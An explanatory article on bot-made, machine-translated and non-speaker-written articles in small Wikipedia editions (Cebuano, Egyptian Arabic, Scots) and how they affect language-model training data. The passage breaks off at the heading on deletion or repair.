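# Machine-Generated and Low-Quality Articles in Small-Language Wikipedias as AI Training Data

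## Why language models are trained on small Wikipedias, and what can be wrong with them

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may copy. Its language editions are separate encyclopedias, each with its own articles and editors and, apart from a few shared principles such as neutrality, its own rules. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 340 active editions, with an estimated 65 million articles between them. The Yorùbá edition, for example, is not a translation of the English one. A town may have a long article in one edition, none in another, and in a third only a stub, which is what editors call an article of one or a few sentences.

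Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no Wikipedia edition. *Is Machine Learning Speaking my Language?* (2020) points out that knowing an edition exists tells you little about it, because editions differ enormously in size, number of editors and the share of their articles that are stubs. Many small editions consist largely of text from bots (programs that create or edit pages automatically), from machine translation, or from people who do not know the language. Developers still train language models, the programs behind chatbots and translation software, on these editions, and for some languages they have little other text to use.

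### How an edition becomes training data

Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, describe a language model as a mathematical function that takes a sequence of words and predicts which word is likely to follow. The model learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software shows it a stretch of text, compares its guess for the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the actual word becomes slightly more probable. Recent models process trillions of words or pieces of words this way. Nobody supplies a grammar or a dictionary, so the model has to infer a language's spelling and syntax from whatever text it sees. If a mistake is common enough in that text, the model will learn it as the normal way to write.

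Wikipedia is unusually easy to use as training data because anyone can download a dump, a dated copy of all the text of an edition. Luke Lindemann, who assembled text samples from hundreds of editions, notes that a dump still contains the editors' formatting codes, which a dataset builder must strip out. In *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, Johnson and Lescak (2022) found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for language models include every article, whatever its quality or subject, so a stub about a village is included along with a carefully reviewed biography. People who make test sets from Wikipedia often use only its best articles.

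Dataset builders trust Wikipedia because its editors correct one another, ask for sources and remove spam, none of which happens on the web at large. Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text of BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018. Some builders also use Wikipedia as a standard for filtering other text, keeping the web pages that most resemble it. Some experimental evidence supports its reputation, at least in English. Tatariya and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained on 745 gigabytes of filtered web text did only marginally better on standard tests than models trained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia. The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia, since many of the test questions came from it.

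This reputation rests on English and a few other large editions, where many people are watching. English Wikipedia has edit filters, anti-vandalism bots and machine-learning tools that flag damaging changes. Smaller editions generally lack such tools and tend to have looser policies. Johnson and Lescak note that a few early editors who like using bots can shape a small edition's content. Many smaller editions also make the built-in tool for translating articles from other editions widely available, whereas English Wikipedia restricts it to a select group of editors.

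English Wikipedia has also had mass-produced articles. When the researcher Jakob Voss compared editions in 2005, he left English out because 36,000 bot-written articles about places would have skewed his statistics. Many of those articles had barely changed a decade later. This hardly matters for English, because volunteers have since written millions of other articles. But 36,000 such articles would make up nearly all of an edition with only a few thousand handwritten ones.

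### How much a small language depends on Wikipedia

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Nicholas and Bhatia classify both Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak, and Haitian Creole as low-resource. Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are still underrepresented online, which limits how well AI systems can serve billions of people.

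Wikipedia editions also differ greatly in size. Google's mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, was trained on the Wikipedia editions of about a hundred languages. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports that it had 15.5 gigabytes of English and about 10 megabytes of Yorùbá, or roughly 1,500 times as much English. A developer who found fault with the English edition could use newspapers, books and forums instead, but replacement text in Yorùbá is much harder to find.

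One might expect the rest of the web to make up the difference. In practice, finding a small language on the web is a hard statistical problem, which Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, worked through at Google. Web pages rarely state their language, so dataset builders rely on language identification, software that labels the language of a text. Suppose that a share *x* of all web text is in the wanted language, that the software recognises a fraction *r* of it, and that it wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of everything else. The share of the collected text that really is in the wanted language is then

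*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

If a crawl covers 100 billion pages and 10,000 of them are in a given language, software that recognises 99% of those pages finds 9,900. If it also wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 of the other pages, it adds about ten million wrong ones, and less than a tenth of a percent of the collected pages are in the right language. When people checked the text from a real crawl, only around 5% of it was in the right language for many of the smaller languages. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the word's letter sequences are common in Oromo. Better methods raised the median share of correct text from 5.5% to 71.2%, which still leaves plenty of noise.

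Wikipedia is useful to people building training datasets because each edition is already labeled by language, which saves them from having to search for text in that language. The label does not guarantee that the text is good, or even that it is in the language.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set built from almost a hundred snapshots of the web. It covers 1,868 pairs of a language and a script, so a language written in two alphabets counts twice. In 1,320 of these pairs, or 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This figure doesn't show how much small languages depend on Wikipedia alone, since a collection made up entirely of Bible translations would also count. Many of the collections are also tiny, and only 1,226 of the pairs have more than 100 documents. The method contributes to the result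 too, because for many languages the identification software was trained mainly on Bible translations and so learned to recognize a narrow range of writing.

In September 2025 MIT Technology Review cited a 2022 finding that Wikipedia was the only readily available online text for 27 languages. The finding almost certainly comes from *Crawling Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), by Körner, Helfer and colleagues. They run a portal in Leipzig where volunteers submit web addresses containing text in neglected languages, and a program then collects the text. Between 2016 and 2022 people submitted jobs for 134 languages, and for 27 languages all the text collected through the portal came from Wikipedia. The count therefore covers only what volunteers sent to one project, and nobody searched the web for other text in those languages.

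In the same project, the collection for Rundi, the main language of Burundi, grew from about 3,000 sentences to more than 17,000 after language experts sent in 49 web addresses. For Xhosa, in South Africa, the portal gathered over 63,000 sentences, only 8% of them from Wikipedia. Datasets therefore depend on Wikipedia partly because other text is scarce and partly because little effort has gone into finding it. Dataset builders who work on a thousand languages at once seldom have speakers to ask, so this distinction may not help them much.

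Wikipedia also influences training data that contains few of its articles, because developers use it to calibrate the software that selects other text. A poor edition can therefore make it harder to find better text in the same language. Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of each language's most common words, partly from Wikipedia, to discard web pages that contained too few of them. For some languages, the source text included so much English that English words ended up in the lists, and the team had to correct for this. Caswell and colleagues found a related problem in the examples used to train their language identifier. For some languages, the Wikipedia text was full of census figures in identical sentences.

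### Three ways for an edition to go wrong

"Low quality" covers several quite different things here, and it helps to separate them by how the text came about.

Template articles are made of prewritten sentences with blanks that a bot or an editor fills with data. In the edition in Pangasinan, a language of the northern Philippines, the articles on three Philippine regions consist of the same three sentences, with only the name, population, number of households and area changed. Such articles can be accurate and useful to a reader who wants to know a region's population, but the thousandth one gives a model a new name and some new numbers with almost no new language. Long runs of them also distort word frequencies, although Caswell and colleagues mention some evidence that modern neural models are less sensitive to this than simpler statistical ones. Templates account for most of the articles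 in some editions, of which Cebuano is the best known.

Uncorrected machine translation is text published straight from translation software, without revision by anyone who knows the language. Tatariya and colleagues cite the article on Alexander Fleming in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Most of it is copied directly from the English article, which they connect with translation tools that leave whole sections mistranslated or untranslated. Text of this kind may have a rich vocabulary and cover varied subjects, but its grammar and word choice are wrong. Mistranslation can also introduce factual errors.

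People have also written articles by hand in languages they do not know, as happened on a large scale in Scots and Greenlandic. The Yorùbá and Twi editions appear to contain some of this text. A 2020 study that Tatariya and colleagues cite judged that non-native speakers had apparently written both editions, and found that they lacked necessary diacritics, the marks above and below letters. In Yorùbá these marks show tone and distinguish vowels, so different words can look identical without them. Such articles may be factually accurate and need not resemble one another, but the errors are in the language itself, which a model cannot learn from its English training text.

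An edition can be grammatical, varied and accurate and still present its readers' own country largely as outsiders have described it. This problem is harder to trace to any one cause. A translated article keeps the emphasis of the original, including what its writers thought worth explaining. But even a fluent speaker writing from scratch has to cite sources, and these are often foreign. *MegaWika* (2023), a dataset of Wikipedia passages and the web pages they cite, covers 49 editions other than English, and only a third of their online citations lead to pages in the edition's own language. In the Xhosa, Pashto and Khmer editions, nearly 90% lead to English pages. *MegaWika* lists no Xhosa sources for the Xhosa edition, although the Leipzig portal collected tens of thousands of Xhosa sentences from elsewhere on the web. Software identified the languages in *MegaWika*, so the exact zero deserves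 some caution.

Which checks are useful depends on the type of problem. Deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical documents, catches template articles but not a bad translation, because the translation is unique. A filter for foreign scripts can delete the English letters from an Assamese article, but it misses English in a language that also uses the Latin alphabet. A native speaker who reads twenty articles will spot broken grammar at once but may approve every template sentence, since each is correct on its own. Checking facts against a database will pass a page of true statements written in invented Scots. An edition can also have several of these problems. The Yorùbá edition has thousands of nearly empty placeholder pages in addition to its missing diacritics.

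Anyone judging whether such an edition is fit to train on therefore needs to know how it was written before choosing a test. Page histories and bot accounts can often show this. They then need to estimate how much of the edition is affected, and find out how much of it ends up in actual training sets and how often a model trains on it there. A builder can then filter the edition, train one model on the raw text and another on the filtered text, and compare them. Existing models also need checking for what they have learned of the language and of the facts and attitudes that came with it. A builder needs all of these results to make a sound decision about whether to keep the edition, trim it, give it less weight or leave it out. If the language has almost no other text, leaving the edition out may mean that the model does not learn the language at all.

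## Recognising articles mass-produced from templates: Cebuano and Egyptian Arabic

Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has about 20 million speakers. In November 2026 its Wikipedia edition had 6.1 million articles, more than any other edition except English, and 245 active users. A program called Lsjbot created nearly all of those articles by putting data into prewritten sentences. The Egyptian Arabic edition, with about 1.6 million articles, also consists largely of template text, but its page records list only human authors. A dataset builder who relied on those records would catch the Cebuano articles but miss the Egyptian Arabic ones, so it helps to know what template text looks like.

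### How Lsjbot makes an article

Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist and physicist, edited Wikipedia by hand for four years before he started using bots in 2011. He had come across bots that wrote articles of a sentence or two and thought he could do better, according to *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025).

Lsjbot starts from a record in an online database, usually of species or places. A record for an island might hold its name, country, province, coordinates and height. The bot checks which fields contain data and picks the sentences it can fill in from a few hundred templates. One template amounts to "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family", and for a lion the bot would put in lion, mammal and cat. If a field is empty, the bot leaves out the sentence or uses another that reports that the data is missing. It puts the finished sentences in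 a fixed order, adds a fact box and footnotes, and publishes the page. In 2014 it published about 10,000 articles a day, so nobody could have read each one first.

Lsjbot can only publish sentences that a person wrote beforehand, with names and numbers filled in. Johansson calls these templates its "core language model", but Lsjbot is not a language model, because it was not trained on text and does not predict words.

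He chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language. He is not fluent in it, and she helped him write the templates. The wording of some six million articles therefore depends on a few hundred sentences that the two of them wrote.

The article on Cayo Rabihorcado, a small Cuban island, is typical. Its text appears in OPUS, a public collection of translated texts for machine translation research. The table below splits the text into phrases, with a close translation and the data each phrase needs.

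| Cebuano text | English | Data in the blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Pulo ang Cayo Rabihorcado sa Kuba. | Cayo Rabihorcado is an island in Cuba. | type of place, name, country |
| Nahimutang ni sa lalawigan sa Las Tunas, | It lies in the province of Las Tunas, | province |
| sa habagatan-sidlakang bahin sa nasod, | in the southeastern part of the country, | position within the country |
| 600 km sa habagatan-sidlakan sa Havana ang ulohan sa nasod. | 600 km southeast of Havana, the capital of the country. | distance, direction, capital |
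| Naglangkob kin og 0.63 ka kilometro kwadrado. | It covers 0.63 square kilometers. | area |
| Ang yuta sa Cayo Rabihorcado daghan kaayong patag. | The land of Cayo Rabihorcado is very flat. | a label for the terrain |
| Naglukop ni og 1.6 km gikan sa amihanan ngadto sa habagatan | It extends 1.6 km from north to south | length |
| ug 1.4 km gikan sa sidlakan ngadto sa kasadpan. | and 1.4 km from east to west. | width |

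A fact box adds the island's height, coordinates, time zone and number in GeoNames, a free database of place names. According to footnotes in similar articles, the bot calculated heights and terrain from a separate set of elevation data. The article on Pine Lake in Ontario opens with the same sentences, with "lake" in place of "island", Canada in place of Cuba and the distance given from Ottawa. An article about a Japanese beach also uses these sentences, with the distance given from Tokyo.

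### How one mistake ends up in thousands of articles

Phiddian reports that volunteer editors found grammatical errors in many of the Cebuano pages, and sometimes factual ones, which she attributes to imperfect translation. In the short text above, *kin* appears to be *kini* ("this") with its last letter missing, and *daghan kaayong patag* is literally closer to "very many flats" than to "very flat". Other templates put *kaayo* ("very") before the adjective, as in English and Swedish, although in Cebuano it normally comes after. One sentence describes 54 people per square kilometer as *medyo hilabihan populasyon*, roughly "a fairly excessive population". An error in a template recurs in every article that uses it.

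The program can also assemble sentences incorrectly. The article on Big Music Creek in Arkansas should place the creek 1,400 km west of "Washington, D.C., the capital of the country", but a sentence about the Mississippi interrupts that phrase, so "the capital of the country" follows "Mississippi River". The article on a river in Wisconsin has the same fault. The program probably mistook the period in "D.C." for the end of a sentence. If so, the fault could affect any article about an American river that uses that combination of templates.

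Other errors come from how the data was processed. The article on the plant *Veronica alaskensis* credits its description to three botanists, one of whom is called "Amp;". Web pages store the ampersand as a code containing those letters, and a program somewhere between the database and the article turned the ampersand into "and" but kept the rest of the code as a name. In the Cayo Rabihorcado box, the area of 0.63 square kilometers becomes "0 sq mi" because the conversion rounds to a whole number.

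A single error in the database can make several sentences in an article wrong. If GeoNames had the wrong coordinates for a village, Lsjbot would give the wrong distance from the capital, part of the country, terrain and nearest town. These statements would agree with one another, so a reader could not find the error by comparing them. Correct data can also produce a misleading article if the template does not suit the subject. Far West Coast Marine Park lies in the waters off South Australia, but its Cebuano article calls it a park, describes the surrounding land as very flat and gives the height of the nearest high ground.

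Later corrections to a database do not reach articles that Lsjbot has already published. The footnotes in the article on the Japanese beach cite a GeoNames record last updated in October 2013 and downloaded in February 2017. Someone would have to run the bot again or edit the page by hand to update it, and the bot has been largely inactive since 2021.

English Wikipedia had the same trouble much earlier. In 2002 a bot called Rambot wrote articles on 33,000 American settlements from census data, and Wikipedia's page on bot-created articles records an error in about 2,000 of them, or 6%. Popular Science's *This Robot Has Written More Wikipedia Articles Than Anyone Alive* reports that Johansson has acknowledged some glitches in his own bot's articles and claims to have corrected them. No comparable error rate is available for the Cebuano articles, so their overall accuracy is hard to judge.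 Template errors can at least be traced to a database entry, a template or the program, and someone who finds the cause can search for every other article it affected.

### How the bot-written editions grew

Bots were adding articles to the Cebuano edition even before Lsjbot arrived. The edition opened in June 2005 and had 1,400 articles in November 2006. Over the next few months, bots added thousands of articles on French municipalities, and by February 2007 it had 26,511. The total was still only about 30,000 at the end of 2012. Lsjbot began creating articles that December, and the edition passed 100,000 in February 2013, 600,000 that August, a million in July 2014 and two million in February 2016. It then gained three million more in 18 months, or about 5,500 a day. In July 2015 almost 96% of its articles were about living things. Johansson later turned to geography, and by Phiddian's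 figures the bot has written about four million articles on places and two million on plants and animals.

Only 16 of 309 Wikipedia editions had reached a million articles when Wilson (2020) described the Cebuano case in *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. GMA News' *Cebuano Wikipedia, the world's second-largest Wiki edition* repeats Wilson's report that a volunteer administrator, Guilherme Morandini, had found that a bot created 99.12% of the Cebuano articles.

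Johansson also ran Lsjbot on the Swedish Wikipedia and the one in Waray, another Philippine language. The table gives rounded figures for late 2026 and includes Volapük, a nineteenth-century invented language whose edition grew similarly.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6,116,000 | 245 | 25,000 |
| Waray | 1,267,000 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Volapük | 59,000 | 47 | 1,300 |
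| Swedish | 2,631,000 | 4,560 | 580 |

The last column roughly indicates whether people can maintain the articles a bot has made. If all 245 active Cebuano users each checked ten articles a day, they would need almost seven years to check every article once.

The Swedish Wikipedia had enough editors to change course. Lsjbot wrote the edition's millionth article in June 2013, and by then it had created 454,000 articles, nearly half of the total. The edition reached 3.8 million articles in 2016, but its editors became unhappy with shallow, duplicate and outdated articles. Lsjbot stopped creating articles there that November, and the editors began deleting articles. By December 2021 fewer than 2.8 million were left. Editors of the Waray Wikipedia never agreed on whether they wanted the bot, so it stopped creating articles there too, but most of its articles are still online.

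### The disputes over closing Volapük and Cebuano

The argument about whether such an edition should exist began with Volapük, which has perhaps 200 speakers. In 2007 an editor, Sérgio Meira, wrote programs that pasted data about French, Italian and American towns into translated templates. The edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 in November. Meira hoped the growth would draw attention to the language and attract new learners. Critics objected that he was putting quantity far ahead of quality.

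In September 2007 one of them proposed closing the edition, but after a long and sometimes bitter discussion, the decision in November was to keep it. A milder proposal in December, to remove all the bot articles and move the rest to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new editions, failed in January 2008. By 2022, however, editors had deleted most of the bot articles.

Meira proposed ranking editions by the length of their articles on a fixed list of essential subjects. Adding thousands of stubs about French towns does not improve an edition's position in that ranking.

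The 2018 Cebuano proposal went further. Its supporters wanted to delete the whole edition, including the small share of articles that people had written, and start again.

Defenders of bot articles could point first to coverage. Popular Science mentions Lsjbot's stub about Basey, a town in the Philippines. When Typhoon Yolanda struck Basey, people could use the stub to find out about the town and where it was. Databases also cover places that volunteers tend to neglect. Phiddian describes research by Heather Ford and her team at the University of Technology Sydney, which found that English Wikipedia's portrayal of Australian places concentrated more on cities and less on natural features than the Cebuano edition's did. Johansson has similarly argued that, without bots, an encyclopedia mainly reflects the interests of the young men who write most of it.

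He also hoped that the articles would give later editors a frame to build on, and that with enough of them, readers would come, some would become editors, and the edition would grow richer. He retired Lsjbot partly because these readers and editors had not appeared. According to Phiddian, the Cebuano edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, compared with more than 100 million for English Wikipedia. The bot may not account for all of this gap, since the Tagalog edition, in the country's most widely spoken language, gets only about two million. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions, attributes the gap to a colonial history that devalued local languages.

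Lim thinks that Johansson meant well and that the facts in his articles are sound, but he describes considerable harm. Even before Lsjbot, the Cebuano edition embarrassed Philippine editors because it was full of articles on French municipalities and had little on subjects that matter to Cebuano speakers. The bot's enormous output then set off a "race to the bottom", in which other Philippine editions competed on article counts. The Tagalog edition grew to about 80,000 articles before Lim and his colleagues began removing the short ones, which cut the total roughly in half. The Cebuano edition had too few editors to correct or expand the bot's articles.

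The proposal found little support, and the Language Committee, the volunteer body that handles opening and closing editions, rejected it. The official Philippine Wikimedia Community had strongly opposed it. A few local editors were already trying to improve the articles, partly with Johansson's help, and deletion would have destroyed human-written work along with the bot's. Another argument was that English Wikipedia's guidance lets its community decide whether a bot should create articles, so it would be odd to give Cebuano editors less say over their own edition.

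These are good reasons to keep an encyclopedia online, but they do not show that its text is good training data. Dataset builders can leave an article out of a training set without deleting it from Wikipedia, and researchers later tested whether filtering the Cebuano edition improves a model trained on it.

### Egyptian Arabic: template text under human names

Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken language of Egypt, has had its own Wikipedia edition since 2008. The separate Arabic edition uses the standard written language. In *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) compared these two editions with the much smaller Moroccan Arabic one. The Egyptian edition had 1,621,745 articles, almost 400,000 more than the Arabic edition.

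Two registered users had created nearly all of the edition's articles. HitomiAkane made 1,436,430, or 88.57% of the total, and Al-Dandoon made 113,468, or 6.99%. The next most productive person made 18,334. The top two were both administrators until May 2020, when the stewards, volunteers with authority over all editions, removed their administrator rights because the two had abused them and had created articles on a massive scale without authorization.

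According to Alshahrani and colleagues, the mass production used simple templates and Google Translate to turn English articles into Arabic, and nobody checked the results for errors. The articles therefore combine two problems from the previous section, repeated sentences and uncorrected machine translation. Some of the most repeated phrases contain *illi*, the Egyptian word for "which", so someone must have adapted at least part of the template text to the dialect. The text between those phrases may still contain machine translation errors.

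Page records in the Egyptian edition don't show that articles were mass-produced from templates. In the Arabic edition, an approved bot called JarBot created 29% of the articles, and in the Moroccan edition DarijaBot created 34%. Both run under accounts registered as bots, so anyone can find their articles with a simple search. The same search finds no articles in the Egyptian edition, because every creator is a registered human user. A builder who judged quality by the share of bot-created articles would therefore rank the Egyptian edition as the best of the three.

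How much of the edition is template translation is less certain than how much the two accounts created. Alshahrani and colleagues give several figures that do not fit together:

- They write in their introduction that a few users translated more than one million articles this way, which would be at least 62% of the edition.
- In their analysis of authors, they put the template-translated share at 42.72%, or about 693,000 articles. They credit this to two works from 2022 and show no calculation.
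- In their discussion, they treat everything that the two accounts created, 95.56% of the edition, as automated translation.
- When they needed examples to train detection software, they labeled only 155,275 articles as template-translated, less than 10% of the edition.

The 95.56% figure comes from a straightforward count of articles by the two users, so it includes any they wrote by hand and leaves out translations by other people. The 42.72% figure might reflect an earlier state of the edition or a narrower definition of template translation, but there is no way to tell without the calculation.

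The figure of 155,275 is low because the researchers wanted clear examples rather than every case. An article counted only if one of the two users had created it between December 2019 and December 2023, it had fewer than five edits and fewer than three editors, and at least half of its editors were bots. The researchers used another 11,126 older articles, with more edits and more human editors, as examples of human writing. That left 569,706 articles without a label, more than three-quarters of those they examined. Some of these may well be template translations that received a fifth edit.

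Dataset builders can most safely quote the 95.56% figure if they describe it as the share created by two accounts. The share of template translation is probably large, but the study does not establish it.

### Signs of template text in a dump

Repetition is the easiest sign to see once software replaces every number and capitalized name with a blank. In the Cebuano edition, this makes the openings of the articles on Pine Lake and Cayo Rabihorcado almost identical. The edition's sentences follow few patterns. In a sample of 100 from OPUS, ten give the highest point near a place, ten describe the terrain, nine name the vegetation around a place, and nine assign a species to its genus and family. None of the 100 is about a person, an event or an idea.

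Arabic script has no capital letters, so that shortcut does not work for Egyptian Arabic. Alshahrani and colleagues counted repeated phrases instead. In ordinary writing, a long sequence of words recurs much less often than a short one. In the Arabic edition, the most common five-word sequence appears 141,880 times and the most common ten-word sequence only 38,790 times. In the Egyptian edition, the figures are almost the same, at 222,964 and 222,935. The phrases come from stock explanations of astronomical terms such as the celestial sphere. If each article contains them once, they appear in about 30% of the articles the team could analyze.

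Counts of repeated phrases are more informative when the phrases are also read. The most common ones in the Moroccan edition are formatting codes for drawing charts, which the extraction software failed to remove. Census sentences that look like genuine template text appear further down the list. Even the Arabic edition has tens of thousands of copies of sentences about households and resident couples, so one large count is not enough to classify an edition as mass-produced.

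Article length is another quick indicator. Alshahrani and colleagues used software that drops articles of fewer than 50 words. They report that it removed 46% of the Egyptian edition, but their totals (736,158 articles kept out of 1,621,745) imply about 55%. It removed 28% of the Arabic edition and 30% of the Moroccan one. The remaining Egyptian articles averaged 100 words, compared with 300 in Arabic.

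The simplest vocabulary test divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It gave the Arabic and Egyptian editions the same score, 0.010, but the score falls as a collection grows, so it is a poor way to compare collections of different sizes. A better measure is how many words of running text pass, on average, before repetition pushes the share of different words below 72%. The average was about 46 words for Egyptian, 71 for Arabic and 90 for Moroccan.

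The range of subjects can also help identify an edition built from templates. Bots fill templates from databases, so their articles tend to cover things that are catalogued in long lists, such as towns, rivers, beetles and galaxies. In 2013, 79% of articles in the Volapük edition had map coordinates, compared with 12% to 20% in most editions.

Traces of the database often remain in the text. Cebuano articles have GeoNames numbers, download dates and notes about elevation data. Articles on a beach in Japan and a beach in Malta cite the same climate source with the same access date, 30 January 2016. Some sentences exist only because a database field was empty. Articles on a beetle from the Azores and on a crab end with the same statement that the database lists no similar kind, a detail a human writer would usually leave out.

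The final check is who created the pages and when. A dump of the current text does not include full page histories, so a builder has to download those separately or request them from Wikimedia's servers. Sudden growth is suspicious, such as the half million articles that the Cebuano edition gained between February and August 2013. Hundreds of thousands of pages with the same creator and almost no later human edits are also suspicious. The search should cover every account, because the two that matter in the Egyptian Arabic edition are not registered as bots.

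## Recognising text by people who do not know the language: Scots and Greenlandic

Wikipedia's records listed people as the creators of the Egyptian Arabic articles, but much of the text came from templates and translation software. The records for the Scots edition looked similar, with one account behind an enormous number of articles. The owner of that account had put the articles together by hand, but he did not know Scots.

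Scots, the traditional language of lowland Scotland, is closely related to English and separate from Scottish Gaelic, a Celtic language. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that the 2011 census recorded 1.5 million speakers and that UNESCO lists the language as vulnerable.

### How a reader found the Scots articles

On 25 August 2020 Ryan Dempsey, a Scots enthusiast from Northern Ireland who had studied the language, posted about the Scots Wikipedia on Reddit under the name Ultach. According to Vice's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia written by American in mangled English*, he had happened to check one article's edit history and found an editor who had created thousands of other articles. Dempsey could tell from the text that this person did not speak Scots.

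The editor was a 19-year-old American who had started in 2013, when he was 12. In seven years he made more than 100,000 edits, creating tens of thousands of pages and expanding others. The National, a Scottish newspaper, reported that Dempsey inferred the editor's method from the results. The editor seemed to write an article in English, look up individual words in online Scots translators, and keep the English word when he found no replacement.

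He appears to have acted in good faith. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) credits him with a genuine desire to promote the language. He never claimed to be fluent. On his user page he rated his Scots at two out of five and at another time three, although *News and notes* (2020), in Wikipedia's newspaper *The Signpost*, suggests that one would have been more accurate. Some newspapers emphasised that he was also an administrator of the edition, but nobody had accused him of misusing an administrator's powers.

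When he learned what speakers thought of his work, he apologized and told the other editors they could undo all of it. By then, people on social media were harassing him and friends who had nothing to do with Wikipedia, as Paul reported in *US Teenager Left ‘Devastated’ After Scots Wikipedia Translation*.

### Why the counts differ

Dempsey found more than 20,000 articles by this editor. Other reports gave nearly 23,000, and Paul gave around 27,000 without explaining where the number comes from. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) put the editor's share at "a fifth or even a half" of the edition. The figure of more than 60,000 in Input's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia was written in garbled Scots by an American* is wrong, because the whole edition had only about 60,000 articles.

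The figures for the editor's share differ partly because he stopped updating the running total he posted in 2018. Vice reports that, by Dempsey's count, he was then responsible for well over a third of the edition's articles, which numbered about 55,000. Anyone who wanted a figure for 2020 had to make a new count or guess. Counts of 20,000, 23,000 and 27,000 out of 60,000 articles give shares of 33%, 38% and 45%, which accounts for most of the range in the press.

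People were also counting different things. The figures above are for articles he created, but he also expanded many that others had started, and Verdict concluded that he had probably affected most of the pages in the edition. This wider group matters more to a dataset builder, because removing every article the account created would leave his sentences in pages that others had started.

The Signpost reports that articles he had never edited also contained poor and ungrammatical Scots, so even a complete list of his edits would not identify every affected article.

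### One sentence, word by word

Input quotes the opening of his article on villages. The table splits the quotation into three parts and gives the English that results from replacing the altered words without changing the word order.

| Article text | English | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| A veelage is a clustered human settlement or community, | A village is a clustered human settlement or community, | veelage |
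| larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun, | larger than a hamlet but smaller than a town, | smawer, toun |
| wi a population rangin frae a few hunder tae a few thoosand | with a population ranging from a few hundred to a few thousand | wi, rangin, frae, hunder, tae, thoosand |

Of the 30 words, 21 are identical to the English. Most of the other nine are good Scots. *Wi*, *frae*, *tae*, *toun* and *hunder* are everyday forms, while *veelage* looks like the English word with a vowel changed to suggest a Scottish accent. But an English reader would not need to look up any word in the sentence. A Scots writer might have used *clachan* for a small village, or *a wheen* instead of "a few".

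A single definition shows little about grammar, since "a village is a settlement" has the same structure in Scots and English. The differences are easier to see in longer passages. For example, Scots can add *-s* to a verb after a plural noun, as in *the bairns plays* ("the children play"). Someone who looks up one word at a time will not learn this, because the dictionary entries for "children" and "play" do not mention it.

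For comparison, the organizer of a later event to repair the articles wrote about the affair in the Scots Language Centre's *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday’s editathon*. The organizer withholds the American's name with the words *whase name a willnae mention*, where the verb ending *-nae* means "not". The same short passage uses *ahint* for "behind", *anent* for "about" and *hing* for "thing".

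Dempsey's post claimed that the articles had almost no Scots vocabulary, that the little they had was usually wrong, and that their grammar was always that of standard English. The village sentence fits the first claim fairly well and is consistent with the third. It is poor evidence for the second, because most of its Scots forms are correct.

Some of the other examples in the press are weaker evidence. Paul cites a sentence about "Scotched English" as making little or no sense, but its meaning is clear. It defines Scotched English as standard English that someone has *buskit for tae mak it leuk lik Scots*, or "dressed up to make it look like Scots". A word-by-word lookup would be unlikely to produce *for ordinar* ("usually"), which appears in the same sentence, or *twa-three* ("a few"), which appears in the next. The writer seems to have known Scots and to have been describing the same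 fault that Dempsey later complained about.

The National quotes a line about telekinesis that includes the words *movnig ebjocts*. These are scrambled English words that no Scots dictionary would have supplied, so they may well be a joke or vandalism by someone else. Anyone who judges an edition by eye without knowing the language could easily throw out good text or blame the wrong person for bad text.

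A model trained on thousands of sentences like the one about villages would learn English syntax with a few words substituted. Rivero (2020) pointed out in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* that some models might learn Scots entirely from these pages, because there is so little other text. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, told him that developers often test their models on Wikipedia as well. If the training and test texts have the same faults, a model could score well for writing bad Scots.

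### Why it went on for seven years

The Signpost says the problem went unnoticed because any real community of Scots-speaking editors had left by 2012, the year before the American began. The people still monitoring the edition were not native speakers, and his articles looked Scots enough to them. The Signpost suggests that one or two active native speakers could have raised the alarm years earlier.

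People outside the edition had noticed its poor quality. Dempsey said it had become a running joke among Scots enthusiasts, and the Scots Language Centre agrees that some had long been pointing out that something was wrong. But someone who did not know Scots would have had trouble judging complaints about the site, because many people look down on the language itself.

A dataset builder could not have judged from people's reactions to Scots Wikipedia whether its articles were in good Scots. In 2008, five years before the American's first edit, the literary editor of Scotland on Sunday called the site a parody at worst, and a Conservative politician dismissed it as a cheap attempt to create a language, but the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language was pleased that it was doing well. Slate reported in 2014 that someone had proposed closing the edition because they mistook it for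 a practical joke.

People also disagreed about the harm. Dempsey thought the editor had possibly damaged Scots more than anyone else in history. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics at the University of Aberdeen, told Verdict that well-meant efforts by hobbyists help people who claim that a minority language isn't a real one. But Matthew Fitt, who translated the first Harry Potter book into Scots, thought a young American's interest showed that Scots was more than a parochial dialect.

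The Scots writer Alistair Heather called the articles harmless. He told The National that the pages would not exist if Scots speakers had been using the site. He may be right about human readers, who can ignore a bad website, but his argument doesn't apply to training data, because a Wikipedia dump includes even the articles that no Scots speaker has ever read.

### Deletion or repair

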